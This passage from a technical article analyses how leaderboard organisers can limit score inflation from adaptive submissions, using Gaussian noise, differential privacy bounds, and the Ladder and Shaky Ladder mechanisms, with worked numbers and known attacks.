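Checking submissions for such combinations is difficult in general. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) notes that detecting maliciously crafted database queries is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. An attacker could also split the data in three instead of two, which would take more queries.

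Diffix deals with these attacks by adding noise in layers. In the department example, one layer depends on the department and another on the age. Averaging over ages removes the age layer but leaves the department layer. *Diffix Elm* adds a layer that depends on which people the query counts, so different queries that count the same people share that layer.

Copying this last idea would be a mistake on a leaderboard. The natural equivalent is noise that depends on which questions a file gets right, and therefore on the hidden answers. On a multiple-choice test, a participant could change one answer from A to B. If the reported score stayed exactly the same, the set of correctly answered questions had not changed, so A and B must both be wrong. If only part of the test set counts towards the public score, the same trick would show which questions count. *When the signal is in the noise* exploited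 this kind of leak in Diffix, whose noise depended on the records that a query selected. The organiser should therefore derive the noise from the submitted answers and the secret key alone.

Fixing the noise in this way stops only exact repetition. It does nothing against the majority attack, in which the attacker submits many different files once each, so the formula with 1 + c² still applies. It has some value because it is easy to implement, gives identical submissions identical scores, and removes the easiest way for a participant to recover an almost exact score. A limit on the total number of submissions, including repeats and near-repeats, works against every attack described here.

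## How the noise must grow with the number of submissions

An organiser who limits the total number of submissions knows the largest possible k and can choose the noise accordingly. The best noise multiple grows only as the fourth root of k.

### Balancing the two errors

Suppose the attacker uses the plain majority vote. The organiser wants to keep two errors small: the noise on each reported score, which has a standard deviation of c/(2√n), and the inflation of the attacker's final file. When k is small compared with nc², the inflation is about √(k/n)/(π√(1 + c²)). For c of 3 or more, √(1 + c²) is close to c, so the two errors add up to about

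(1/√n) · ( c/2 + √k/(πc) ).

The test-set size appears only in the factor 1/√n. It sets the unit for both errors and has no influence on the best noise multiple. Inside the brackets, the noise term rises with c and the inflation term falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at c² = 2√k/π, which gives

c ≈ 0.8·k^(1/4).

For k submissions and a test set of n questions, the organiser should add noise of about 0.4·k^(1/4)/√n to the accuracy scores, and an attacker will be able to inflate their score by about the same amount. The table applies this rule to a test set of 10,000 yes/no questions, with errors in percentage points.

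| Submissions (k) | Best c | Noise | Remaining inflation | Inflation with exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 28.8 |
| 100,000 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 49.4 |

Hardt's preferred value of c = 3 is best for about 200 submissions. With 10,000 submissions, c = 3 would add only 1.5 points of noise but leave 10 points of inflation, for a total of 11.5 points, compared with 8 for the best c.

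The organiser needs only a rough estimate of k. The best value of c doubles when k rises sixteenfold, and using half or twice the best value raises the sum of the two errors by only 25%. An organiser who planned for 1,000 submissions and received 16,000 would therefore have a total error 25% above the minimum.

The rule also depends little on how good the attack is. Repeating the calculation for the weighted vote gives c ≈ 0.9·k^(1/4). For an attacker who fixes all but the last query in advance, Wang and colleagues' upper limit is √k/c standard deviations of sampling error. Balancing the noise against this limit gives c = k^(1/4).

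Small test sets cannot support many submissions under this rule. For 10,000 submissions, the noise would be 12.6 points on a test set of 1,000 examples and 40 points on the 100 private ARC-AGI tasks, for which the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores. The organisers could have used less noise, because random guesses solve almost none of those puzzles and the majority-vote attack would fail. But no useful amount of noise would have protected 100 yes/no questions from that many submissions.

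### A guarantee against every participant

The calculation above covers only known attacks, but since 2015 researchers have proved that noise of the same order works against every possible way of choosing submissions. They call each submission to be scored a query, and the Gaussian mechanism answers each query with the test-set average plus fresh Gaussian noise. Smith states that when the noise has a standard deviation of about k^(1/4)/√n, the mechanism answers k adaptive queries with an expected error of order k^(1/4)/√n. The error is the largest gap between the reported and true answers across all k queries.

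Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved the first version in 2015. Their analysis needed about √k/α^2.5 examples to keep all k answers within α of the truth, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, reduced this to √k/α², which is about 3 times smaller when α is 10 percentage points and 10 times smaller when α is 1 point. Exact feedback needs about k/α² examples. At a fixed accuracy, doubling the test set therefore doubles the number of submissions it can support with exact feedback and quadruples the number with noisy feedback.

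The theorem allows every submission to depend on all earlier scores. If submissions come in r batches, and participants see the scores for one batch before preparing the next, a different mechanism achieves an error of order √(r·log k / n). *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) points out that knowing r lets an analyst calculate an error bound before starting. A leaderboard organiser could keep r small by publishing scores once a month, say. For k = 10,000 and ignoring constants, the error with batches is smaller than k^(1/4)/√n only when there are ten batches or fewer.

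### Why differential privacy prevents overfitting

The proof relies on differential privacy, which researchers first developed to protect personal records. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

With small ε and δ, swapping one example hardly changes the probability of any outcome. The argument that this prevents overfitting has five steps.

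**Each noisy score is private.** Swapping one test example changes a model's test-set accuracy by at most 1/n, which is 2/(c√n) standard deviations of the noise. For n = 10,000 and c = 8, that is 1/400 of a standard deviation.

**Many noisy scores together are still fairly private.** Small shifts in k scores add up like independent pieces of evidence, so the total shift grows with √k, even when participants choose submissions adaptively. In the same example, the combined shift after 10,000 submissions is a quarter of a standard deviation.

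**Anything participants compute from the scores is as private as the scores.** If a participant sees only the scores, the final submission depends on the test set only through them, so swapping one test example also hardly changes which file the participant is likely to submit.

**A privately chosen submission overfits only slightly on average.** Suppose the organiser had drawn a different example in place of one in the test set. Privacy implies that the participant would have chosen any given final file with nearly the same probability. The original example would have played no part in that choice, so the file would be as likely to get it right as any new example. When the original example is in the test set, the file can therefore be only slightly more likely to get it right. Averaging over all n examples, Bassily and colleagues conclude that the expected test-set accuracy differs from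 the expected true accuracy by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. For ε = 0.03 and negligible δ, that is about 3 percentage points.

The same holds for the worst of the k submissions. The argument uses a hypothetical monitor that is given the true accuracy of every model, watches the whole competition and picks the submission with the largest error. The monitor uses only the scores and the true accuracies, so its choice is also private and the previous step applies to it. To turn this bound on the average error into one that holds with high probability, Bassily and colleagues imagine about 1/β competitions on separate test sets, with one monitor picking the worst submission from all of them. If each competition had more than a β chance of a large error, the monitor would find one at least half the time, and its average error would be larger than the previous step allows.

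The fourth root comes from setting the noise σ equal to the approximate bound on inflation. The total ε after k scores with noise σ is about √k/(nσ), and the inflation is at most about ε. Solving σ = √k/(nσ) gives σ = k^(1/4)/√n.

The argument gives a bound on the expected inflation of a single final file that is close to what attackers can achieve. Bassily and colleagues also prove a version that uses total variation distance, which is the most that swapping one example can change the probability of any event. For the Gaussian mechanism, this version gives a bound of 2Φ(√k/(c√n)) − 1. At k = n = 10,000 and c = 8, the bound is 10 points and the weighted vote gains 4.9. When c is large, the bound is always about twice the vote's gain, so a better attack or proof could improve on these results by at most a factor of about two.

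*The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (Nissim, Smith and colleagues, 2018) shows why the proof uses privacy instead of only requiring that nobody can overfit to each release. It constructs about log n procedures that are each almost perfectly safe alone, but whose combined outputs let someone find a query whose answer on the sample is almost as wrong as possible. Privacy avoids this problem because it degrades gradually as an organiser combines releases.

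### What the guarantee requires in practice

The theorem gives only an order of magnitude. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out explicit constants. They write the variance of the noise as 1/(2n²ρ), so a smaller ρ means more noise. Their Theorem 2.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − β, all k answers are within τ of the truth, where

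τ = √( (1/(2nβ)) · min over λ of (2ρkn − ln(1 − λ))/λ ) + (1/(2n)) · √( ln(4k/β)/ρ ),

and λ ranges from 0 up to but not including 1. The first term covers overfitting and the second covers the noise. The organiser chooses ρ to make the sum as small as possible.

For k = 1,000 submissions, an error of at most 10 points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 103,000 examples and noise of 2 points. Using fresh data for each submission would require about 530 examples per submission, or 530,000 in total, by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

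However, the second term appears to be too small by a factor of two. The paper's own tail bound for normal variables gives (1/n)·√(ln(4k/β)/ρ) for the same noise. In a direct check, the largest of 1,000 noise draws with a standard deviation of 2 points is typically 6.7 points, but the printed term allows only 4.7. With the larger term, 1,000 submissions require about 200,000 examples and noise of 1 point, or c = 9.

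| Submissions | Fresh data for each | Gaussian mechanism, as printed | Gaussian mechanism, noise term doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41,000 | 33,000 | 61,000 |
| 1,000 | 530,000 | 103,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 million | 341,000 | 672,000 |

With the doubled term, the guarantee improves on using fresh data only above about 200 submissions. Rogers and colleagues similarly find that all bounds of this kind improve on the simple method only when both the dataset and the number of queries are large. Even the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, would be too few for any row of the corrected column.

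The guarantee requires far more examples than the known attacks would justify. An organiser would need something like 10,000 examples to keep 1,000 noise draws and the inflation from a majority vote within 10 points. Most of the difference arises because Rogers and colleagues bound the average squared error and then use Chebyshev's inequality to turn it into a 95% guarantee. This multiplies the typical error by 6.3, when normally distributed errors would need a factor of only about 2.2. The factor grows quickly with the required confidence. At 99.5% confidence, the corrected formula needs 737,000 examples for 1,000 submissions, more than the 645,000 needed to test each submission on fresh data. Earlier bounds depend much less on the confidence level, but their other constants are so large that they guarantee nothing on small test sets.

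Rogers and colleagues also tested the bound on the average squared error with an attack. They drew 5,000 examples, each with k + 1 random signs. Across the examples, the first k signs formed k random answer files and the last formed the hidden labels. The attacker saw a noisy score for each file and then submitted one final query, a vote weighted by the log-odds of each score. Rogers and colleagues proved that, with exact scores, no other single adaptive query in this setting has a larger error. They chose the noise separately for each k to minimise the proven bound, and averaged 100 runs. The proven and realised root-mean-square errors stayed within a factor of 2.5 of each other even at k = 50,000, ten times the number of examples. The slip in the noise term does not affect this comparison, which uses the noise variance directly.

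The mean-square bound is therefore realistic for a determined attacker, but may not be for ordinary participants. Rogers and colleagues proposed Guess and Check because of this gap. It tests optimistic error estimates on held-out data instead of assuming the worst case.

### Counting the information in the scores

The bound on squared error comes from information theory. Russo and Zou showed that a query chosen from earlier results can overfit only as far as those results contain information about the test set. This is measured by the mutual information I, the average amount that the published scores reveal about the test set. Rogers and colleagues proved a corrected version of the result, in which the average squared gap between test-set and true accuracy is at most 1/(4n), the ordinary sampling variance, if I is zero. If I is large, the bound is slightly more than 2I times that variance,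 with I in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats).

This gives another way to derive the limit for an attacker who fixes all but the last file in advance. Each noisy score then carries at most about 1/(2c²) nats of information, so k scores carry at most about k/(2c²). The inflation is therefore at most about √k/c standard deviations of sampling error, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. With c = 8, the scores of 10,000 submissions carry at most 112 bits, about 1% of the answer key on a test of 10,000 yes/no questions, but they still allow an inflation of up to 6.3 points.

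Mutual information is an average, so it gives weak guarantees about rare events. A leaderboard that published its whole answer key with a probability of 1%, and otherwise published nothing, would leak only 1% of the key on average, but one time in a hundred every participant could score 100%. This is why an error bound based on mutual information alone grows with 1/√β as the allowed failure probability β shrinks. Differential privacy rules out such a leaderboard unless δ is at least 1%. Smith describes how differential privacy also limits approximate max-information, a stricter measure that caps the information leaked in nearly every outcome. With that measure, the error bound grows only with the square root of log(1/β).

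### Whether the noise should be Gaussian

The majority attack depends on detecting many small differences in the underlying score. For a given variance, Gaussian noise makes these differences hardest to detect, because the normal distribution has the lowest Fisher information of any distribution with that variance.

Laplace noise is a common alternative, with a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than Gaussian noise. When the noise is several times larger than the sampling error, a plain majority vote gains about 1.8 times as much under Laplace noise as under Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, and about 1.4 times as much as the weighted vote gains under Gaussian noise. An organiser would therefore need Laplace noise with a standard deviation about 40% larger to protect as well as Gaussian noise does.

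A different weakness of Gaussian noise is that it has no upper limit. Among 1,000 submissions, the largest noise is typically 3.4 standard deviations, and among 10,000 it is about 4. A guarantee that covers every score must allow for these extremes, which is why the second term of Theorem 2.1 contains a logarithm.

Noise with a fixed maximum would avoid this, but uniform noise is a bad choice. If the noise is never more than 5 points, a file reported at 55.1% must have scored above 50%. An attacker could keep only the files with such conclusive scores and discard the rest. The share of these files falls only in proportion to 1/c, whereas Gaussian noise divides the effective number of submissions by about c². Dagan and Kur showed in 2020 that bounded noise can work if its distribution fades smoothly towards the limits. Their mechanism removes the dependence on the unluckiest draw and still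 has the best possible order of error for a private method.

Removing the extremes of the noise offers only a modest gain on a leaderboard. The maximum size of the noise can't be smaller than its standard deviation, so with 1,000 submissions the worst error shrinks by at most a factor of 3.4. The actual gain is smaller because the distribution must also fade out smoothly. The size of the noise therefore matters more than its exact shape, as long as the shape has no sharp peak or edges.

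### Limits on any method that answers every submission

Hardt and Ullman proved in 2014 that no efficient mechanism can accurately answer many more than n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman lowered this limit to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014). Every mechanism is now known to have error of at least order √k/n for some data distribution and some attacker. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) points out that such lower bounds assume a mechanism must work for every distribution, so particular kinds of data might allow much better guarantees.

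The proofs use fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers devised to trace leaked copies. The attacker knows a long list of items but not which n of them are in the sample. It asks randomly chosen queries and, for each item, keeps a running tally of how well the answers match that item's values. Items in the sample influence the answers, so their tallies drift upwards. Once the attacker has identified enough of them, it can ask a query whose value is high on the sample and low everywhere else. Leaderboard participants usually have a different problem, because they know the questions but not the answers, but the limit applies to any mechanism that is guaranteed to be accurate against every participant.

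Randomness is also necessary against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that such an attacker can make any deterministic mechanism fail after roughly n queries, whereas randomised ones can survive about n². If the mechanism has b secret random bits, roughly n + b queries are enough. An organiser who generates all the noise from a short secret key is therefore safe only against attackers with limited computing power. All real participants are limited in this way, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, Cohen and colleagues also show that an efficient deterministic mechanism can answer about n² queries from such attackers.

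These results left a large gap between the error of Gaussian noise, k^(1/4)/√n, and the lower bound of √k/n. For n = k = 10,000, these are 10 and 1 percentage points, ignoring constants. Nissim and colleagues closed the gap for mechanisms whose answers nobody can use to find a query that overfits the sample. They showed that such mechanisms need about √k/α² examples to achieve error α. Every general-purpose method known at the time had this property, including the Gaussian mechanism, so any real improvement had to come from a different approach.

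Many researchers hoped to prove the same limit for all mechanisms. Lyu and Talwar (2024) made some progress in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, with an attack that needs few rounds but many queries in each. In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues disproved the limit for all mechanisms in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, by giving a mechanism that needs only about √k/α + 1/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors. Its error is of order √k/n + 1/√n, which nearly matches the lower bound. As long as k is below about n, adaptive submissions then have little more error than submissions fixed in advance.

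The new mechanism splits the test examples into several blocks and gives every example a weight, instead of reporting the plain test-set average. It answers each query with the first block's weighted average plus some noise. It then checks that answer against the next block and, if the two differ too much, adjusts the weights in both blocks. For instance, if the first block's answer was too high, the mechanism lowers the weights of the examples in that block on which the submission did well. Further blocks check the earlier ones in the same way, up to a final block with equal weights. Each block needs only about a quarter as many corrections as the one before it, so the final block leaks very little information.

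This saves examples because the first block no longer needs strict privacy. With plain Gaussian noise, ε limits the inflation directly, so ε has to be as small as the error the organiser will accept. In the new mechanism, the later blocks correct the inflation, so the first block can use a much larger ε. The noise needed for k answers is about √k/(nε), so a larger ε means less noise.

Gribelyuk and colleagues had their results verified in the proof checker Lean, but the theorem does not provide numbers that an organiser could use. It multiplies √k/α + 1/α² by an unspecified power of ln(2k/(αδ)), where δ is the failure probability. For k = 1,000 submissions and an error α of 10 points, √k/α + 1/α² is 416 examples, compared with 3,162 for √k/α², which is about 7.6 times fewer before constants and logarithms. At δ = 5% the logarithm is about 13, so it could cancel the saving on a leaderboard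 of this size. For a million submissions and an error of 1 point, the reduction is about 90 times, and the new approach is much more likely to need fewer examples.

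## Adding noise while reporting only improvements

The limits on answering every submission exist because the organiser promises an accurate score each time, even for submissions nobody would use. The organiser of a public leaderboard can promise less, because the table only needs to show the best result so far. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, uses the term "leaderboard principle" for the idea that researchers only care whether a model improved on the previous best. An organiser who accepts this principle can withhold individual scores from most submissions, which gives an attacker much less information to exploit.

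### Leaderboard error

Blum and Hardt turned this weaker promise into a definition. Participants submit models f₁, …, f_k, and each model may depend on everything the leaderboard has shown so far. Write acc(f) for the true accuracy of f and R_t for the score on display after t submissions. The leaderboard error is

max over t ≤ k of | R_t − max over i ≤ t of acc(f_i) |.

The error can be large because the displayed score is inflated or because it does not reflect a better model. A model worse than the current best needs no estimate.

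Exact feedback does badly even on this easier measure. After a majority attack, the final file has the highest displayed score, and that score is too high by an amount of order √(k/n).

### The Ladder

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's rule for keeping this error small, has one setting, a step size η. If a submission's test-set accuracy exceeds the displayed score by more than η, the organiser displays the new accuracy, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the displayed score does not change. With a step of 1 point, submissions scoring 71.3%, 71.9%, 72.4% and 70.0% would produce the displays 71%, 71%, 72% and 72%. The second participant learns only that their submission did not beat the displayed 71% by more than 1 point.

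The proof counts possible histories, as in the argument for exact scores, but there are now far fewer of them. The display can rise at most about 1/η times. To write down everything the leaderboard has ever shown, it is enough to list the submissions at which the score rose and the new value each time. For n = 10,000, k = 1,000 and a step of 5 points, the logarithm of the number of histories is at most about 250. With exact scores it is about 9,200. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every model that could appear in any history, Blum and Hardt showed that the leaderboard error exceeds ε + η with probability at most

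exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4k/η) + 1 ).

A small step η lets the displayed score change often, which raises ε to about √(1/(ηn)), ignoring logarithms. A large step hides real improvements smaller than η. The two sources of error are equal when η is about n^(−1/3), and the leaderboard error is then of the same order.

For 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the best step size is about 5 points, and the formula guarantees an error of at most 16 points with 95% probability. For a million submissions, the bound is 19 points. To lower the bound to 10 points, an organiser needs about 43,000 examples for 1,000 submissions and 67,000 for a million. The explicit guarantee for the Gaussian mechanism required about 200,000 examples for 1,000 submissions, although it covers every score, not only the best one.

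The Ladder uses no randomness, yet it tolerates any number of adaptive submissions from an attacker with unlimited computing power. This is consistent with the result of Cohen and colleagues on deterministic mechanisms, because that result concerns mechanisms that must answer every query accurately.

### Several accounts

The Ladder can run separately for each team, but its guarantee then depends on every participant having only one account. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, extended the theorem to a participant with M accounts and found an error of order (M·log k / n)^(1/3), so eight accounts double the error. If a participant opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder gives no protection, because each account's first submission always receives a score.

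Hiding the scores and showing only the ranks does not help either. Zheng described how an attacker with two accounts can exploit a leaderboard that ranks participants precisely. The attacker changes one answer at a time and submits from whichever account is behind. If that account moves ahead of the other, the change was correct. Repeating this eventually gives a perfect score.

Blum and Hardt suggested running one Ladder for each rank rather than one for each team. The organiser tests a new submission against first place, then second place and so on, regardless of who submitted it.

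Zheng also gave a rule of thumb for choosing the step, which is 1,000 examples for a precision of 10 points and a million for 1 point. This follows from η = n^(−1/3) but leaves out the constants and logarithms. Zheng's theorem, which is slightly tighter than Blum and Hardt's, requires about 25,000 examples for 10 points when a participant with one account makes 1,000 submissions.

### A step size that adjusts itself

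A fixed step is hard to choose before a competition begins, because a step that suits early submissions may be too coarse once the leading models differ by half a point. Blum and Hardt therefore proposed a parameter-free version. The organiser computes the standard deviation s of the per-example differences between the new submission's errors and those of the current best, and displays the new score only if the improvement is larger than s/√n. This amounts to a paired test at a significance level of roughly 0.15.

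The required improvement is smaller when the two models fail on the same examples. On 10,000 examples, two independent sets of coin-flip predictions have s ≈ 0.71, so one must beat the other by 0.7 percentage points. For two good models that differ in correctness on only 4% of the examples, s is about 0.2 and the required improvement is 0.2 percentage points.

The parameter-free Ladder worked well in both of Blum and Hardt's experiments. They replayed the 1,785 submissions that Kaggle had processed in its photo quality contest, and only a few places changed within the top ten. An attacker also gained little by submitting random files. Even with no required margin of improvement, only about nine of 4,000 random files set a new record on average, because each record makes the next one less likely. An attacker who votes with only the record-setting files therefore gains at most about √(log k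 / n).

But the significance test is only a heuristic, as Blum and Hardt say, because it ignores adaptivity and the number of tests. Zheng found an attack that exploits this, in which the participant submits a file with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, then swaps a single 1 with a single 0 in each new submission.

The attacker changes two answers at once because correcting one improves the score by 1/n, which equals the bar, s/√n, but does not exceed it. Correcting two improves the score by 2/n, while the bar rises only to about 1.4/n, so the leaderboard reports the improvement and the attacker keeps the change. An attacker who knows nothing about the answers corrects both in one change out of four. After n/2 submissions, covering all the questions in pairs, the score reaches about 75%, the same as after n/2 submissions that change one answer at a time under exact feedback. The fixed-step Ladder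 stops this attack because changing two answers cannot improve the score by a step of several points.

### The Shaky Ladder

Hardt added noise to the Ladder in 2017 to reduce how much each displayed score reveals. The resulting rule, the Shaky Ladder, has a noise scale σ and a margin λ, which acts as the step size. Hardt states the rule in terms of error rates. In terms of accuracy, the displayed score starts at zero, and the organiser draws one random number, the threshold noise, and keeps it secret. For each submission, the organiser then does the following.

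1. Compute the test-set accuracy and add fresh noise to it, for use in the comparison only.
2. Add the margin and the threshold noise to the displayed score. The result is the bar that the submission must clear.
3. If the noisy accuracy is above the bar, display the test-set accuracy plus a second fresh draw of noise, and replace the threshold noise with a new draw.
4. Otherwise, leave the display unchanged.

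The example below starts with a displayed score of 70.0%, a margin of 3 points and threshold noise of +0.4.

| Submission | Test-set accuracy | With comparison noise | Bar | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.1 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 70.0 |
| B | 74.0 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 70.0 |
| C | 74.2 | 74.5 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| D | 75.1 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

Submission B beat the displayed score by 4 points, but the noise happened to keep it off the leaderboard. Submission C passed the threshold, and the organiser displayed its accuracy with new noise of −0.7. The new threshold noise was −0.5, which set the next threshold at 76.0.

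The organiser needs separate noise for the comparison and the displayed score because a submission that passes the comparison has probably had noise in its favour. Displaying the same noisy number would overstate its score.

The threshold noise lets the leaderboard reject many submissions with little privacy loss. If 500 submissions in a row fall below the threshold, swapping one test example can raise the accuracy of each by at most 1/n, so all 500 would still fail if the threshold noise were 1/n higher. The noise is almost as likely to take that higher value, so one small shift in it is enough to offset the swap for all 500 rejections. Releasing 500 noisy scores would need a separate shift for each. This method of answering many comparisons is the sparse vector technique from differential privacy. The total privacy loss depends mainly on the number of times the display changes and grows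 with the square root of that number.

Hardt proved that the leaderboard error is at most of order

log(k)^(2/5) · log(kn)^(1/5) / n^(2/5).

The theorem uses Laplace noise, although Hardt's simulation of the majority attack used Gaussian noise. Allouah and Duchi later generalised the Shaky Ladder to leaderboards with several rankings. Their version keeps the sparse vector technique for the comparisons but adds Gaussian noise to the released scores. For a single ranking, its error has the same exponent as the original's, so changing the released noise to Gaussian does not change the rate.

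### Where the exponent 2/5 comes from

The leaderboard error α cannot be much smaller than the margin, because the leaderboard doesn't show smaller improvements. If the margin is about α, the published score can change about B = 1/α times. Only these B scores reveal much about the test set, however many submissions there are.

Publishing B exact scores can inflate a later submission's score by about √(B/n). Substituting B = 1/α and setting this equal to α gives α^(3/2) = n^(−1/2), so α = n^(−1/3), which is the Ladder's rate. With the best amount of noise, the error after B published scores is only about B^(1/4)/√n, the rate Smith gives for the Gaussian mechanism. The same steps give α^(5/4) = n^(−1/2), so α = n^(−2/5).

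The next table compares these two rates with n^(−1/2), the order of the ordinary sampling error, in percentage points and ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Test-set size n | Ladder, n^(−1/3) | Shaky Ladder, n^(−2/5) | n^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The Shaky Ladder's error bound is smaller than the Ladder's by a factor of n^(1/15), which is only 1.8 at 10,000 examples and 2.5 at a million. Differences in the logarithms and constants can easily outweigh this factor. For k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, including the logarithms raises the Ladder's bound from 4.6 points to 11.7 and the Shaky Ladder's from 2.5 points to 9.5.

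### What the theorem guarantees at realistic sizes

The constants matter even more. Hardt's proof fixes every setting once n, k and the failure probability β are known:

δ = β/(kn), ε = ( ln(k/β)·√ln(1/δ) / n )^(3/5), σ = √ln(1/δ)/(εn), λ = 4·ln(4k/β)·σ.

For n = 10,000, k = 1,000 and β = 5%, these give ε ≈ 0.038, σ ≈ 0.0114 and λ ≈ 0.52. The noise is reasonable, since Laplace noise with scale 0.0114 has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, about three times the sampling error and close to the level Hardt favoured after the simulation. The margin of 52 points is unusable, because if the first model scored 60%, the next would need about 112% to change the displayed score.

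The margin is so large because the proof requires it to be at least four times the largest plausible noise. Each submission uses three noise draws, so there are about 3,000 in all, and the largest is typically almost 10 points. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, the largest would typically be only about 6 points.

The error bound is the sum of the margin, twice the largest noise, and an overfitting term of 18ε√B, where B, the number of changes, is at most 4/λ. With these settings, the first two terms come to 78 points and the third to as much as 190. An accuracy can never be wrong by more than 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even with ε chosen to minimise the sum, the total stays above 200 points.

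The guarantees compared below are in percentage points, for 1,000 submissions and a 5% failure probability, with the best step size for the Ladder.

| Test-set size n | Ladder | Shaky Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 44 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.7 | 18 |

By this calculation, the Shaky Ladder needs about 45 million examples to guarantee an error of 10 points, about a thousand times as many as the Ladder. Although its theorem has the better exponent, its guarantee is worse at every size in the table. Hardt says that the settings are meant for the proof and may not suit practice, and that the simulation appeared to need less noise than the theorem uses. A tighter analysis would surely improve these numbers. For now, the Ladder without noise gives organisers a better proven bound on a real test set. The reasons to add noise are the better exponent and the attack described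 next.

### The shifted majority attack

The plain majority attack fails against the Ladder because random submissions soon stop beating the best score so far. Hardt's shifted majority attack gets around this by using questions whose answers the attacker already knows. Real test sets often include easy questions like these.

Suppose the attacker knows the answers to half of a 10,000-question yes/no test, and the Ladder's step is 1 point. In the first file, the attacker answers all the known questions wrongly and guesses the rest by coin flip, scoring about 25%. In each later file, the attacker corrects enough of the known answers to raise the expected score by 2.5 points and flips new coins for the rest. Chance moves the score by much less than that, so almost every file sets a new record and receives a score. The attacker subtracts the part due to the known answers to get the score of the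 coin flips. After about 20 files, the attacker has corrected all the known answers and takes a majority vote on the unknown questions as usual. If the known answers stayed the same, a new file would beat the first by a full point only about once in 40 tries, and later records would be rarer still.

The number of scores the attacker can extract is roughly the share of known questions divided by the step size. A smaller step makes the leaderboard more responsive to real improvements but easier to attack.

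This trade-off is the reason for the lower bound. Hardt calls a leaderboard rule faithful if, with probability at least 2/3, every new score it displays is within 1/(2√n) of the submission's test-set accuracy. Hardt proved that no faithful rule can have a leaderboard error of smaller order than n^(−1/3).

**A leaderboard can answer general queries.** If its error is at most α/2, someone can use it to estimate the population average of a quantity g between 0 and 1. They submit an artificial model whose score combines half of g with a known baseline, and raise the baseline by α/2 at a time until the displayed score changes. They can then calculate the average of g to within α from the new score and the baseline. Each query uses up at most 3α/2 of the available range of one half, so the leaderboard can answer about 1/(3α) queries, which takes fewer than 1/α² submissions in total.

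If the leaderboard is faithful, the answers extracted from it are also faithful, which makes them vulnerable to the majority attack. After k answers, the attack produces an error of order √(k/n).

The two results give a lower bound on the error α. With k = 1/(3α), α must be at least of order √(1/(αn)), and therefore at least of order n^(−1/3).

Hardt counts both of Blum and Hardt's rules as faithful. This is right for the parameter-free version, which rounds to 1/n, and for the version in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, which does not round. But the original Ladder rounds to multiples of η. With η = n^(−1/3) and 10,000 examples, rounding alone can move a score by 2.3 points, much more than the 0.5 points that the definition allows. However, rounding gives little protection against a shifted attack, because the attacker can adjust the number of known answers to place the expected score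 on the boundary between two displayed values. The displayed score then shows whether the coin flips did better or worse than average, and the majority vote needs no other information.

The lower bound does not apply to the Shaky Ladder because its noise is too large for the published scores to be faithful to the test-set accuracy. At the settings above, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points around that accuracy. The attacker can still shift the files and collect about as many scores, but learns less about the hidden answers from each one.

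### Improving on n^(−2/5)

Hardt also identified an obstacle to proving the conjectured leaderboard error of order n^(−1/2). The first step of the lower-bound proof works for any accurate leaderboard, faithful or not, so a leaderboard with that error would give a way to answer about √n adaptive queries, each with an error of the same order. The best general method known in 2017 answered k adaptive queries with an error of k^(1/4)/√n, which is n^(−3/8) for k = √n. On 10,000 examples, the conjectured error is 1 point and the general method's error is about 3 points. The general method's error at k = n^(2/5) is n^(−2/5), so even a small improvement on a leaderboard error of n^(−2/5) would have beaten the best known method for adaptive data analysis, which nobody had done in the preceding years.

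In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi noted that the best known rule for a single ranking still needed about α^(−5/2) examples for an error of α, while the proven minimum was about α^(−2).

Two months later, Gribelyuk and colleagues published a mechanism that removes this obstacle. It answers all k submissions accurately, so the organiser can run a leaderboard by displaying the highest answer so far. The error is about √k/n + 1/√n, which for up to about n submissions is of order n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors. This proves Hardt's conjecture in that range. No rule can do better than √(log k / n), even when participants choose every model in advance, so further work could improve the error only by logarithmic factors.

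For larger k, the √k/n term dominates. It stays below n^(−2/5) until k reaches about n^(6/5), which is 63,000 submissions for 10,000 examples. Beyond that, the Shaky Ladder has the better rate because its error grows only with the logarithm of k. It may be possible to combine the two approaches so that only published improvements count towards k. With an error of n^(−1/2), there would be at most about √n such improvements, well within what the new mechanism can handle. The rate would then hold for almost any number of submissions. This would require proving that rejected submissions leak as little under the new mechanism as they do under the sparse vector technique.

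## Other ways to randomise the reported score

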